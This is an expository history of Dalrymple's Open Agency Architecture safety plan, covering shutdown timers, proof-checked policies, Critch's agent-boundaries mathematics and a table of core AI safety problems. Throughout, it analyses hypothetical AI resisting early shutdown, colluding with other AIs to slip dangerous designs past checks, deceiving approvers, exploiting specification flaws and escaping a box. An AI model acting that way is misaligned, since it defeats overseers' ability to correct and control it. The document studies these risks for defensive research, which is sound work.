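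In the usual theory, an agent has an endless future in which to collect rewards, so even a tiny chance of being switched off threatens a huge loss and gives it a reason to resist. Dalrymple's agent instead has a clock and a reward that depends on the time. Suppose it has ten minutes to fold laundry and can earn between 0 and 1 point a minute. When the time is up, it gets no more points if it has shut down and loses 1,000 points if it is still running. The penalty is 100 times the most it could earn from the laundry.

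| What the agent does | Points for the laundry | Average points after the deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds perfectly and shuts down | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Folds nothing and shuts down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Folds perfectly, with a 2% chance of still running | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| Folds perfectly and keeps running | 10 | −1,000 | −990 |

An agent with more than a 1% chance of still running loses more than 10 points on average, so it would do better to fold nothing and make sure it stops. The best policy therefore shuts down in time with at least 99% probability, provided that some policy can be certain of doing so. If the penalty is *C* times the most that the task can earn, the probability is at least 1 − 1/*C*. The agent also has no reason to tamper with its clock, because the result would be a large loss by its present values.

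MIRI had tried to design an agent with a shutdown switch and found that the agent would have an incentive either to prevent people from pressing the switch or to make them press it. A timer avoids this because the deadline arrives whatever the agent does. But the timer solves an easier problem, since the agent still has a reason to stop people from turning it off before the deadline. If it could secure itself against shutdown in two of its ten minutes, it might do so whenever it estimated the chance of an early shutdown at above 20%. Dalrymple accepted that the timer hardly counted as corrigibility, because nobody can correct the agent while it runs.

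Readers raised further objections. The researcher John Wentworth pointed out that other agents may have longer plans. One of them could offer to help the folding robot with the laundry now in return for something that would serve its own interests later, and the robot would have no reason to refuse. Another reader worried that an agent not quite sure it had shut down might leave something behind to finish the job, and that this would outlast the deadline. Dalrymple answered that a moderate penalty would make such a precaution not worthwhile. The reader replied that an agent with its task finished and half a day left would have no better use for the time than making small improvements. Dalrymple thought it might help to have the agent minimise something like its energy use once it had done well enough.

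The theorem is about the optimal policy, which training rarely finds. A trained agent may have learned a different aim that has no deadline and affects its behaviour only in unfamiliar situations. Experiments could refute the thesis by showing that agents trained this way often keep running past the deadline or try to extend their influence beyond it. In the full architecture, the model checker is supposed to catch such agents.

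The timer could not make the manager safe without that check because, as Dalrymple pointed out, any agent with enough time and means to save the world also has enough to take it over. The length of the manager's term was unsettled. In the December post, Dalrymple imagined that the founders might choose some number of decades. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week for the manager and a minute for the policies beneath it. A short term leaves less time for errors in the model to accumulate, and lets people start again if they dislike the result.

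### The discussion under the post

Dalrymple opened the discussion by posting and answering some likely questions. One was about "inner misalignment", in which training produces an AI whose real aims differ from those its makers rewarded. Dalrymple replied that the bad behaviour is what matters, and that model checking, unlike ordinary debugging, could rule out behaviour that violates the specification, whatever its cause.

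Dalrymple also compared the plan with Stuart Russell's proposals for "provably beneficial" AI. Dalrymple had once been among the critics who objected that a proof about a model proves nothing about the real world, but by December 2022 agreed with Russell that people could plausibly make good enough models. They still differed on how machines should learn what people value. Russell wanted machines to observe human behaviour, while Dalrymple preferred to have people state their wishes in conversation. Dalrymple thought this was practical only because the stopgap would need very little information about human values.

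Another question was why people should write a formal specification rather than rely directly on their informal judgement of a plan. They don't carry a specification in their heads, and they are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple answered that informal judgement is inconsistent, both between people and within one person, and that written laws seem to have done a great deal to reduce the harm people do to each other. As for length, he said that at least three people had reviewed every one of the several billion lines of Google's code. That shows that organisations can review a great deal of formal text, but not that they can recognise a missing requirement, which is harder than finding a bug.

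One reader condensed part of the plan into a puzzle about strawberries. The task is to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level, and to do nothing else important. This is harmless, but an AI that could do it would have to be very capable. In the reader's version, people make an enormous effort to build a model that runs from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They then write down the claim to be proved, which is that a policy puts two such strawberries on a plate and has no other large effect, with high probability in every model in the set. A powerful but untrusted AI searches for a policy and a proof that the claim holds for it. If the AI finds both, people run the policy.

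The reader, who was trying to explain the idea rather than defend it, named two difficulties. The first was that finding such a policy is roughly the same task as building an aligned AGI. The second was that the AI searching for the policy could exploit any flaw in the statement's wording or in the model to satisfy the statement without doing what people meant. But the reader thought such a statement would still be good to have, and wondered whether it might be somewhat useful even if it could not quite withstand a superintelligence.

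Dalrymple reportedly accepted this reader's request for a toy example. The example would have to show that the policies that pass the test all pursue their goal in a new and milder way, without exploiting every advantage as far as possible. The request was reasonable, because the plan depends on such policies existing and a small example would take little work to build. In April 2023, the toy *Super Mario* was still on Kolly and Segerie's to-do list.

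Other readers thought the plan too big or too slow. One suggested simulating much simpler worlds first and using them to test new forms of government. Another expected AI to overtake people within five years. He or she preferred fast simulations based on video-game technology, in which developers could train and test AIs without formal proof.

Dalrymple had also prepared for an objection from Nate Soares of MIRI, and quoted a criticism of Drexler's ideas under Soares's name. According to this criticism, developers who split an AI into separate services either lose what makes it intelligent or end up with one service so capable that the whole alignment problem reappears inside it. Using people and narrow AIs to avert disaster would therefore be an attempt to avoid the central problems. A second comment, headed "GPT-3.5-Nate", called the plan "a really interesting proposal". The language model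 GPT-3.5 wrote it in imitation of Soares, after Dalrymple gave it some of his criticism of related ideas.

Dalrymple accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that the planning stage would contain something close to an AGI, and said that the formal specification and the model checker were there to point it at the right goal. If the central problem was to build a system that humanity would be happy to obey forever, he conceded, then the plan avoided it, because time was short and theory had not advanced enough. Another reader defended Drexler, who had never assumed that the separate systems would have limited intelligence. The argument was that easily arranged conditions would make it hard for highly intelligent systems to conspire. Dalrymple agreed, but thought that preventing a conspiracy took careful design and a large number of systems. With only two, he thought, the chance of a conspiracy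 would probably approach certainty as they became more capable.

Another commenter had a less ambitious problem in mind, that of building a system that discovers things its makers don't know, in whatever fields a difficult real-world task requires, without killing its makers. A stopgap can't avoid that problem as easily as the more ambitious one. The commenter also thought the plan might be "playing shell games", though the risk was no greater than with similar proposals.

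The phrase "shell game" comes from a trick in which the ball is never under the cup that the audience picks. *Shell games* (tsvibt, 2022) compares some alignment proposals to designs for perpetual-motion machines. Whenever a critic asks where the energy comes from, the inventor points to a different part of the wheel. Similarly, the designer of an AI may say that each part is too weak to be dangerous, while the whole is supposed to transform the world. The work of figuring out how to do that has to happen somewhere in the system, and people need to know where before they can say what the system is aligned to. tsvibt allows that the location may change in a sound design, just as different beams in a building carry the load when people move the furniture.

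According to the reply in the thread, the modelling stage would mostly organise existing science. The superhuman ingenuity would be in the planning stage, and it would be engineering, not the discovery of new laws of nature. This answers the charge of a shell game, but it also means that an extremely capable planner searches for the best results in a model that people wrote. The planner might realise that an accepted theory can't be quite right, work out what must be true instead and exploit the difference. The same reply mentioned this danger but described such holes as rare, on the grounds that existing data leave most open questions in physics undecided even for a reasoner with enormous computing power. This intuition is about physics, but a model for ending the acute risk period would also have to cover living things and human societies, where accepted theories are much less exact.

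## 2022 to 2024: agent boundaries as safety specifications

Dalrymple's plan needed a specification that a very capable planner could meet only by being safe. Nobody knows how to write down everything people value, so Dalrymple wanted to specify much less: that no catastrophe happens and, perhaps, that the AI completes a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. This approach depends on the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, one of the plan's four assumptions. ("Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions.)

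The hypothesis is about finite trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions in the world model. It holds that some set of numerical features of these trajectories has four properties:

- People can understand the features.
- Each feature takes values from minus infinity up to 0.
- If all the features are near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
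- Technology within reach of known science can, with high probability, bring all the features to 0.

No feature can rise above 0, so the features can penalise harm but cannot reward an AI for doing extra good. Dalrymple added that during an initial period, while the AI is building its infrastructure, people would score only the difference its own actions make.

Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's comparison with hearing, in which someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. A feature for this could equal 0 up to 80 decibels and fall by 1 for each decibel above that, so a 95-decibel concert would score −15. The limit doesn't make the music good, and silence also satisfies it. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple was optimistic about finding limits that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody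 had a better solution. Kolly and Segerie thought that relying on a partial specification for decades could be risky, given how much influence the AI would have.

Lakin's *Safety First* (2024) reproduces Dalrymple's description of the target, a property called Q:

All principles that humanity's CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't kill everyone

CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. The property Q requires less than CEV but more than bare survival. Dalrymple thought such a property plausible largely because of recent work on boundaries by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, both known for their research at MIRI. In January 2023, Dalrymple's favourite goal for an AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings".

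### Critch's definition

Between July and December 2022, Critch published four posts about the boundaries of living systems, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a country's border. The posts treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. People's preferences differ and are hard to state, but Critch hoped that any intelligent observer could recognise where one living system ends and another begins. Critch speculated that very different living systems would therefore tend to converge on rules for respecting each other's boundaries. Dalrymple liked the idea for a related reason. A powerful AI may describe the world in concepts that are alien to people and keep changing, and the safety specification has to keep its meaning when those concepts change.

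Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives the mathematics. It divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the viscera, is the inside of the system, such as a person's thoughts and organs.
- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the inside mostly controls. It carries actions.
- P, the passive boundary, is the part that the outside mostly controls. It carries perceptions.
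- E, the environment, is everything else.

The boundary should separate V from E in the way that statisticians call a Markov blanket. Anyone who knows the state of a Markov blanket learns nothing more about one side of it by looking at the other. No real boundary is perfect, so Critch measures how far it falls short, using conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the amount, in bits, that learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. The two leaks at time *t* are:

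Infiltration = I(V<sub>*t*+1</sub>, A<sub>*t*+1</sub>; E<sub>*t*</sub> | V<sub>*t*</sub>, A<sub>*t*</sub>, P<sub>*t*</sub>)

Exfiltration = I(P<sub>*t*+1</sub>, E<sub>*t*+1</sub>; V<sub>*t*</sub> | A<sub>*t*</sub>, P<sub>*t*</sub>, E<sub>*t*</sub>)

Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next internal state and actions, beyond what the system's present internal state, actions and perceptions provide. Exfiltration is the information the system's internal state provides about the next state of the environment and the system's next perceptions, beyond what the system's actions and the environment already provide. Taking the average or the maximum over time gives a single figure for a whole history.

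A rock also has an inside and an outside, so Critch adds a condition about decisions. A decision rule maps the system's thoughts, actions and perceptions to probabilities for its next thoughts and actions. A living system follows some such rule, at least roughly, and its choices help keep the rule accurate. E is not an input to the rule, so the rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. In this sense, an organism survives as long as its rule continues to describe it well.

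The neuroscientist Karl Friston had applied Markov blankets to living things for years before Critch did. Critch found a division of the world nearly identical to his own in a book that Friston wrote with two colleagues. But Critch could not tell from Friston's writing what counts as a decision, and rebuilt the idea on Judea Pearl's causal diagrams. Philosophers had also criticized Friston's use of blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that it confuses a statistical tool for drawing inferences with a physical boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

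### A voter and a campaigner

An example with four yes-or-no variables is enough to calculate the leaks. Each day a campaigner tosses a coin to choose "yes" or "no" and mails a leaflet with that answer, which arrives the next day. The voter who reads it always adopts its opinion a day later and puts a matching sign in the window the day after that.

| Variable | Value today | Value tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
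| E, environment | Leaflet that the campaigner posts | A new coin toss |
| P, passive boundary | Leaflet that the voter reads | The leaflet posted today |
| V, inside | Voter's opinion | The leaflet read today |
| A, active boundary | Sign in the window | Today's opinion |

Infiltration is zero because tomorrow's opinion and sign depend only on the leaflet the voter reads today and the opinion the voter holds today. Given those two, knowing what the campaigner is posting today does not improve the prediction. Exfiltration is also zero, because the voter's opinion affects the outside world only through the sign.

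Now suppose that an implant in the voter's brain picks one day in ten at random and copies that day's leaflet into the next day's opinion. Someone who knows the voter's state but not today's leaflet expects tomorrow's opinion to match the leaflet the voter is reading. There is a 5% chance that it won't, because the implant has to act and today's leaflet has to differ from the one being read, so the uncertainty is 0.286 bits. For someone who also knows today's leaflet, the uncertainty is zero if the two leaflets agree and 0.469 bits if they differ, which averages 0.235 bits. Infiltration is the difference between 0.286 and 0.235, or about 0.05 bits a day.

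| Change to the model | Infiltration (bits) | Exfiltration (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The implant copies the leaflet on one day in ten | 0.05 | 0 |
| The implant copies the leaflet every day | 1 | 0 |
| An outside scanner records the voter's opinion every day | 0 | 1 |
| The implant sets the opinion to "yes" every day | 0 | 0 |

The last row is awkward because complete control of somebody's mind scores zero. Mutual information measures how one thing varies with another, and an implant that always does the same thing does not vary. To detect the control, the modeller has to include histories in which the implant is switched off. Critch's condition about decisions also helps, because the voter's old rule of believing the leaflet is wrong on half of all days under the implant. A specification that used only the two leaks would miss this.

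### What Cartesian frames added

Garrabrant had introduced Cartesian frames in 2020, before Critch's posts. In a Cartesian frame, the agent and the environment each have a set of options, and one option from each set together determine a world. If a driver can take a bridge or a tunnel, and the traffic can be heavy or light, the frame is a table of four worlds. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) uses Chu spaces, which are tables of this kind with rules for transforming them, to study how an agent's options change when people describe the agent in more or less detail, or when several agents act together. The same worlds can have many frames, as *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains, so a theorist doesn't have to accept one division between agent and environment as the only correct one.

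Critch describes the boundaries formalism as much like a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent split further into its inside and its boundary. Its measures of leakage, however, come from Pearl's causal diagrams and Claude Shannon's information theory rather than from Cartesian frames. Garrabrant mostly contributed a more general idea of what a boundary could be. *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant 2022) distinguishes sorting objects into those inside and those outside, as with the atoms in a body, from separating the possible states of the world into independent factors. Whenever the first is possible, so is the second, but the reverse is not true. A gene, an idea or an algorithm has no fixed set of atoms but may still have a boundary in the second sense. Critch agreed, and wanted the word "boundary" to cover social boundaries as well as physical ones.

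Garrabrant also suggested that, for people, keeping outside influences from controlling the inside preserves free will, and keeping information about the inside from escaping preserves privacy.

### Violence, cancer and neglect

Dalrymple expected boundaries to rule out deaths from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because a knife or a virus crosses the body's boundary from outside, while a tumour grows inside it. An AI that respected boundaries strictly might even have to leave the tumour untreated. Dalrymple accepted this because the specification only had to make existential safety likely, which did not require it to contain much ethics. That is a fair answer for a stopgap, which only has to keep the AI from killing people.

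Deaths by neglect are a harder problem for boundaries. A reader of *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Chris Lakin's collection of writing on the subject, imagined an AI that takes over the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, though the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. Lakin answered that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be a kind of theft. But a theory of leaks does not define promises or ownership. Dalrymple's original post has a more practical answer, which is that Q would probably combine many properties, and one could be that everyone has the resources for at least their previous standard of living. Lakin likewise expected to need separate requirements for things like clean air and water. With such additions the specification could cover neglect, but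 boundaries would then be only one of many requirements that people still had to get right.

### Consent and persuasion

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. By that definition, a surgeon who removes a tumour commits a violation. Critch's definition is narrower. If two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, and each does so by its own decision rule, they cross each other's boundaries without violating them.

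Dalrymple raised the surgeon's case in February 2024, in a dialogue with Lakin called *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* An overzealous protector of boundaries might stop a surgeon from operating on a patient who had consented. Dalrymple thought the solution would be Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", rules by which agents can open their boundaries to each other, and called it strictly better than boundaries alone if it worked. But Dalrymple did not see how to work out the mathematics. An anaesthetised patient makes no decisions during the operation, so a protocol would at least need rules for how long an earlier decision counts and what could cancel it.

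Some violations seem justified without consent. The reader who imagined the neglectful AI gave the example of killing Hitler in 1940. Lakin considered having an AI minimise the total number of violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism, which judges actions only by their total effect on welfare. Dalrymple, quoted in *Boundaries for formalizing a bare-bones morality*, preferred a "night watchman" that could credibly threaten force but would perhaps only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors.

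Ordinary influence is easier to allow. Light enters a person's eyes, the eyes send signals to the brain, and the person decides what to do. This influence passes through the senses, so it does not count as infiltration. Lies do not count either, as the gullible voter shows. One of Lakin's readers objected that a guarantee against hidden channels is of little use if an attacker can still take over somebody's mind through ordinary ones. The reader thought that the only safe course in a world with a hostile superintelligence might be to take in no information at all for a very long time. Lakin agreed and promised a further proposal. Critch's fourth post does say that an AI must not tamper with a person's perceptions in a way that reduces their ability to make decisions. The rule is sensible, but measuring infiltration does not show whether an AI has followed it, so a specification would need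 some other way to tell manipulation from honest advice.

William D'Alessandro pointed out that philosophers had debated such questions at least since Robert Nozick's work in the 1970s, and urged people interested in boundaries to read that literature before reinventing it. His recommendations included work on republicanism, which distinguishes interference from domination. A person with a kind master suffers no interference but is still at the master's mercy. An AI that could cross anyone's boundary but chose not to would leave people in a similar position.

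### Finding the blanket

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) raises a more basic difficulty, which Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a physical model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and a grasshopper jumps left or right depending on whether it sees a shadow. A Markov blanket here is a fixed set of variables, chosen before anyone knows which way the grasshopper jumps. A blanket around the left-hand spot contains only air in the histories where the grasshopper jumps right, and a blanket around both spots always contains something besides the grasshopper. Demski argues that the only way around this is to start with a model that already has a variable for "the grasshopper", but with such a model, one doesn't need a blanket to find the grasshopper.

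John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any quantity that separates the two sides, not just a fixed set of places. It could be the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski accepted enough of this to mark the post as no longer endorsed. But he noted that an arbitrary quantity may lack the directions of cause and effect that a blanket inherits when it is made from the variables of a causal model. Critch needs those directions to tell actions from perceptions. According to Lakin's summary, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski did not think Cartesian frames solved the problem either, though he saw no fundamental reason why a suitable mathematical structure could not exist.

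Lakin hoped that an AI could find people's blankets by causal discovery, the working out of causes and effects from data. A researcher in the field gave him the impression that this could possibly find agents in the real world. Dalrymple's plan depends less on such a method, because people would help build the world model and could label the humans in it themselves, much as Demski's escape requires. Boundaries would then still be useful for stating what the AI must not do to people, but would not be needed to locate them. The labels would have to follow each person through every future that the model allows.

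Time poses a similar problem. Critch's model uses a single clock for the whole world, which Dalrymple called clearly inadequate. He preferred to record only which events can affect which others. Garrabrant wanted to go further and define boundaries without assuming time at all. Dalrymple thought this might be necessary but would make the definition even harder to find.

### Two workshops

By 2024 the idea had a small community. Lakin organised the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop, which 13 people attended from 10 to 12 February. Lakin's newsletter lists Dalrymple, Critch, Garrabrant and Demski among the attendees. The Foresight Institute, Blake Borgeson and the Long Term Future Fund paid for the workshop, and the blogger Scott Alexander granted another $40,000 for workshops and projects on boundaries. On a funding page that he kept updating, Lakin (2023) says that Dalrymple asked him to plan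 a second, larger meeting. Lakin sought up to $93,392 for it.

Dalrymple told Lakin in the February dialogue that his ultimate aim for the research was to formalise the philosopher Garrett Cullity's prohibitions on harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. For the third, an AI might use boundaries to pick out the humans in its world model and then treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if it could predict them well enough to treat them as part of the environment. Dalrymple also thought boundaries might be useful in the world model itself, because engineers already simulate fluids by dividing them into cells and tracking the flow across each cell's boundary.

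The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop met in Berkeley in April 2024. Many category theorists attended, but Dalrymple was unable to come. *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (Topos Institute, 2024), one participant's account, describes a small group trying to work slowly through a talk on control theory. They found that each of them was silently translating the speaker's symbols into a different branch of mathematics. They had come to discuss what "boundary" and "boundary violation" mean, but had not agreed on what "system" or "dynamics" means.

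The group proposed a shared vocabulary based on a theory of systems by the mathematician David Jaz Myers. An interface is a type of connection, a system is something that has an interface, and an interaction is a rule for joining several systems into a larger one. These terms let the group define a closed system and a simulation, but they still had no definition of a system's state space, of time, or of a part of a system. Critch's measures of leakage need all three. The participant urged the organisers of any later workshop to fix the basic terms in advance.

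The organisers were still looking for money to continue when ARIA opened its programme to applicants that spring. Dalrymple was now the programme's director, and he had added a note to his December 2022 post saying that his ARIA thesis had made most of it out of date. He had pursued boundaries as a goal in his own writing and encouraged others to work on them, but nobody had yet defined them precisely enough for a verifier to check.

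## August 2023: which of the old alignment problems the new plan answered, and which it left out

Boundaries were part of Dalrymple's answer to the traditional worries about advanced AI. On 26 August 2023 he turned a tweet into a post, *A list of core AI safety problems*, which names 13 of those worries and explains how the Open Agency Architecture would deal with each.

In 2022, MIRI's Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points on why he expected AGI to kill everyone. By then he was not asking for "provable" alignment, and he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Dalrymple cites one of the 43 points by number. He also cites a 2014 paper on corrigibility, Omohundro's work on drives that most AIs would share, and machine-learning papers on goals that fail outside training.

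| Problem | Dalrymple's answer | Effect, if it works | Closest points in *AGI Ruin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values are fragile and hard to specify | Specify only the absence of catastrophe and a few tasks | Limits it | 24 |
| Corrigibility is unnatural for an agent with goals | A shutdown timer | Avoids it | 23, 24 |
| Preventing catastrophe takes dangerous capabilities | Contain them and govern their use | Accepts it | 6, 7, 9 |
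| Goals fail in new situations | Proof certificates | Solves it within the model | 10, 12, 16 |
| Most goals give an AI reasons to seek power | Capped scores, deadlines and a penalty for side effects | Limits it | Assumed from the start |
| Plans will be too complex to understand | People check the model and specification, and a program checks the plan | Solves it within the model | 30 |
| A superintelligence can fool people | Don't train it on people's approval | Limits it | 18, 20, 31 |
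| It can hack the software that supervises it | Verify that software | Solves it if the hardware works | None |
| People can't join in deals between superintelligences | Keep the AI in a box | Avoids it | 34, 35 |
| Humanlike minds may be dangerous too | Don't rely on them | Avoids it | None |
| Somebody else may deploy an unsafe AI first | Worldwide limits on computing power | Leaves it to governments | 4, 5 |
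| A boxed AI may escape | Short plans and guarded buildings | Limits it | 36 |
| The outcome should be fair to everyone | Formal bargaining | Limits it | None |

### Asking for less

Yudkowsky thought human values were too complicated to teach an AI on the first attempt. Dalrymple conceded that even his much smaller specification, "no catastrophe", would take a lot of work. He thought most of the difficulty lay in connecting human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI acts. A rule against killing people, for instance, has to describe death in terms of bodies and, eventually, chemistry. He expected physical descriptions to keep their meaning even if AI changed the world drastically.

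One reader described a catastrophe with no obvious physical description, in which AI propaganda leaves everyone effectively insane. Telling such propaganda from honest argument might require a complete account of human values or of good reasoning. Dalrymple replied that the superintelligence would be allowed to argue only that its proposed policy meets the specification in the model. The policy would be a neural network much smaller than the AI that found it, and people would settle questions of value beforehand, with help from AIs no smarter than themselves. These limits protect the people who approve the policy, but protecting the public from the policy itself is a separate problem. Dalrymple admitted that someone could misuse the system by giving it a detailed model of how human brains respond to language.

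Another reader imagined nanobots that take the whole world apart, record how it was and use the recordings in a vast computation. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the moral worth of the computation. Anyone writing a permanent ban on catastrophes would have to settle that question, but a temporary ban could forbid the scenario and allow the question to be answered later.

The shutdown timer makes a temporary ban possible. People can change course at the end of each term, provided that the specification has kept most of them physically and mentally intact. The timer replaces corrigibility, which *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes as a safety net that lets developers test and improve an AI in dangerous settings. Dalrymple did not expect ordinary training to provide that safety net. He agreed that GPT-4 seemed fairly corrigible after training on human feedback, but thought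 this was probably superficial.

### Less to gain from power

Yudkowsky took it for granted that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off. Dalrymple proposed to weaken those reasons through the way the AI's plans are scored:

1. The score has a lowest and a highest value, or is simply yes or no.
2. It covers the whole history, including the AI's actions, so that a good ending can't justify any means.
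3. It stops rising once success is likely enough, for example at 98%.
4. It falls as the world departs from the course it would have taken if no powerful AI had acted.
5. The model leaves human decisions largely open, with no single probability for what people will do.

The third rule matters because, in an uncertain world, an AI can nearly always raise its chance of success by gaining more power. Suppose one plan supplies clean water with 98.5% probability, and another reaches 99.9% by seizing every reservoir. Under the rule's cap, both plans get the same score, so the AI gains nothing from seizing the reservoirs.

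The fourth rule creates a new danger. If the model predicts that a town will hold a market on Saturday, the AI has a reason to make sure it does. The fifth rule is meant to remove this reason. If the town might equally well cancel the market, forcing either outcome could be a departure from what would have happened. The AI then keeps the largest possible departure small by leaving the town alone.

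A reader asked how Dalrymple would measure these departures. Anything useful an AI does will have many small effects on people's lives, and the penalty has to allow those effects but forbid propaganda. The post gives no formula for this. Another reader suggested scoring each plan as though the irrelevant parts of the world had kept their normal values, so that the AI would have no reason to change them or hold them in place. Researchers could try out the cap now because it is simple, but they can't test the penalty until it is defined.

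### What a certificate would have to cover

Dalrymple's remedy for goals that fail in new situations is a proof that covers every state in the model. The proof would put an upper limit on the probability of failure, since nobody knows enough about the world to rule out every unlucky coincidence.

Most of these certificates would not look like the proofs people write in Lean. One type, the reach-avoid supermartingale, is like a Lyapunov function for systems that involve chance. It assigns every state a nonnegative number, which is at most 1 in any starting state and at least 100 in any unsafe state. On average, the number falls with each step until the system reaches its target. A nonnegative number that falls on average rarely grows a hundredfold, so the chance of reaching an unsafe state before the target is at most 1%. A neural network can supply the numbers, and the checker only has to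 confirm that they have these properties.

One reader doubted that this could work even in principle, because a realistic model has far too many states. Dalrymple pointed to interval abstraction. The temperature of a room, for example, can take infinitely many values, but an engineer can group them into bands one degree wide. The chance of moving from one band to the next within a minute might be anywhere from 10% to 30%, depending on the exact temperature. This range is a small credal set, and a calculation that always assumes the worst value in it gives a limit that holds for every temperature. Wider bands make the calculation faster but the limit looser, so a safe policy may fail the check.

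Dalrymple agreed that existing methods would probably not scale well, and that AIs would have to learn how to group the states. He thought the hardest part, and the first to work on, was a framework for building large world models out of smaller ones. Another reader objected that the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism and boundaries was unfinished. Dalrymple accepted this and put the chance that the whole plan would work in time at about 30%.

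In the point that Dalrymple cites from *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that any plan powerful enough to save the world would use facts that people don't know, so people could not check it by working out its effects. Dalrymple answered that, under the division of labour in his original plan, people would check scientific principles and requirements, which are usually far simpler than an engineering blueprint.

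This deals with plans that are too long or intricate to follow, but not with plans that depend on unknown facts. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold. A proof based on thirteenth-century physics would not predict the cold air either. A planner that has to succeed in a model written by people has less reason to rely on unknown physics, but its plan could still trigger an effect of that physics by accident.

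Dalrymple also wanted to remove a common incentive for AI to deceive people. Training an AI on people's approval of its results rewards it for fooling them as well as for doing good work. His plan would use people's reactions to simulated outcomes only to find requirements missing from the specification. People could still overlook a flaw, but training would not reward the AI for hiding it.

### Keeping the searcher in a box

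The AI that searches for policies may be superintelligent, so Dalrymple wanted developers to verify its whole software environment before training it. He cited HACMS, an American military research programme, as evidence that software can isolate a program securely. The AI's computations would be deterministic, to stop information from leaking in. Its plans would be short, so that they could not carry a hidden copy of a superintelligence. Guards would restrict access to the building, and the machines would erase themselves if anybody broke in.

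Yudkowsky expected boxes to hold only weak AIs, because human operators are not secure. He also thought advanced AIs could not be trusted to police each other. They could reason about each other's code, much as two FairBots do, and agree to cooperate among themselves and leave people out. In one of his examples, an AI checks another's designs and lets a dangerous design through in return for half the universe.

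Dalrymple's design has a good defence against the bribe of half the universe, because its proof checker is a program of a few hundred lines and has no goals that a bribe could serve. The AIs that help people write the model and the specification are more exposed. They could agree to leave the same gap in both, and only human reviewers and other AIs would be there to stop them.

### What the plan leaves to politics

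Dalrymple agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop others from building dangerous ones. They differed more on whether governments could gain enough time. Yudkowsky expected five more groups to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He thought an agreement not to build such systems would only postpone this unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. Dalrymple noted that dangerous capabilities seemed, "for now", to need large amounts of computing hardware, which governments could control as they control other very dangerous materials. His plan requires near-universal limits on computing power and monitoring to enforce them, neither of which a proof about an AI can supply.

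The last problem on Dalrymple's list, fairness, has no counterpart in *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky counts any outcome with survivors as success. Dalrymple thought people had a moral duty to seek an outcome that improves life for everyone, and that engineers and governments would cooperate more readily if they felt good about the goal. He proposed the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal.

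The result depends on that fallback. In the earlier example of two towns, one policy is worth 6 points to each, and another is worth 9 to the first town and 2 to the second. If both towns get nothing without a deal, the even policy wins because the product of its points is 36, against 18 for the other. Dalrymple's fallback was a "random dictator", a party chosen by lot to decide. The first town would then be equally likely to get 9 points or 6, an average of 7.5, so it would not accept a deal worth 6.

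A reader objected that under this scheme a few fanatics might want the AI to torture heretics, and everyone else would make large concessions to avoid the risk of a fanatic winning the draw. Dalrymple replied that the dictator could choose only among outcomes that leave nobody worse off than a world without superintelligence, which rules out torture. The reader answered that this restriction might leave no outcomes to choose from. Two fanatics would be enough, if between them they regarded everybody as a heretic and each considered any improvement in a heretic's life a harm. The reader proposed giving people a special say over any preferences the AI adopts about them. Before the bargaining starts, somebody has to decide whether wishes about other people should count, because the answer does not follow from the bargaining mathematics.

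### The problems that dropped out

Dalrymple's list includes two of the six problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda, corrigibility and value specification, but not the other four, which MIRI called highly reliable agent designs. *AGI Ruin* doesn't cover self-trust or logical uncertainty either, and mentions decision theory only as something that would help AIs conspire. By 2022 even Yudkowsky was not presenting these topics as separate ways for AI to go wrong.

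Dalrymple's design does not need a theory of logical uncertainty because nobody acts on an unproved claim. The drawback is that a safe policy goes unused if nobody can prove in time that it is safe.

The puzzles about decisions and embedded agents disappear because people draw the line between the agent and the world. In Kolly and Segerie's notation, the world model takes a state and an action and gives the possible next states. The policy takes past actions and observations and gives probabilities for the next action. The policy is therefore outside the model, as a player is outside a video game. The planner can work out the consequences of any action, including one it will never take, so it avoids the problem that the agent with the two bills faced.

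The real policy still runs on physical computers. If it manages an electricity grid, it may control the power supply to its own data centre. In the model, the policy keeps choosing actions after it cuts that power, while in reality it stops. The modellers can add the data centre to the model, but they first have to notice that it matters.

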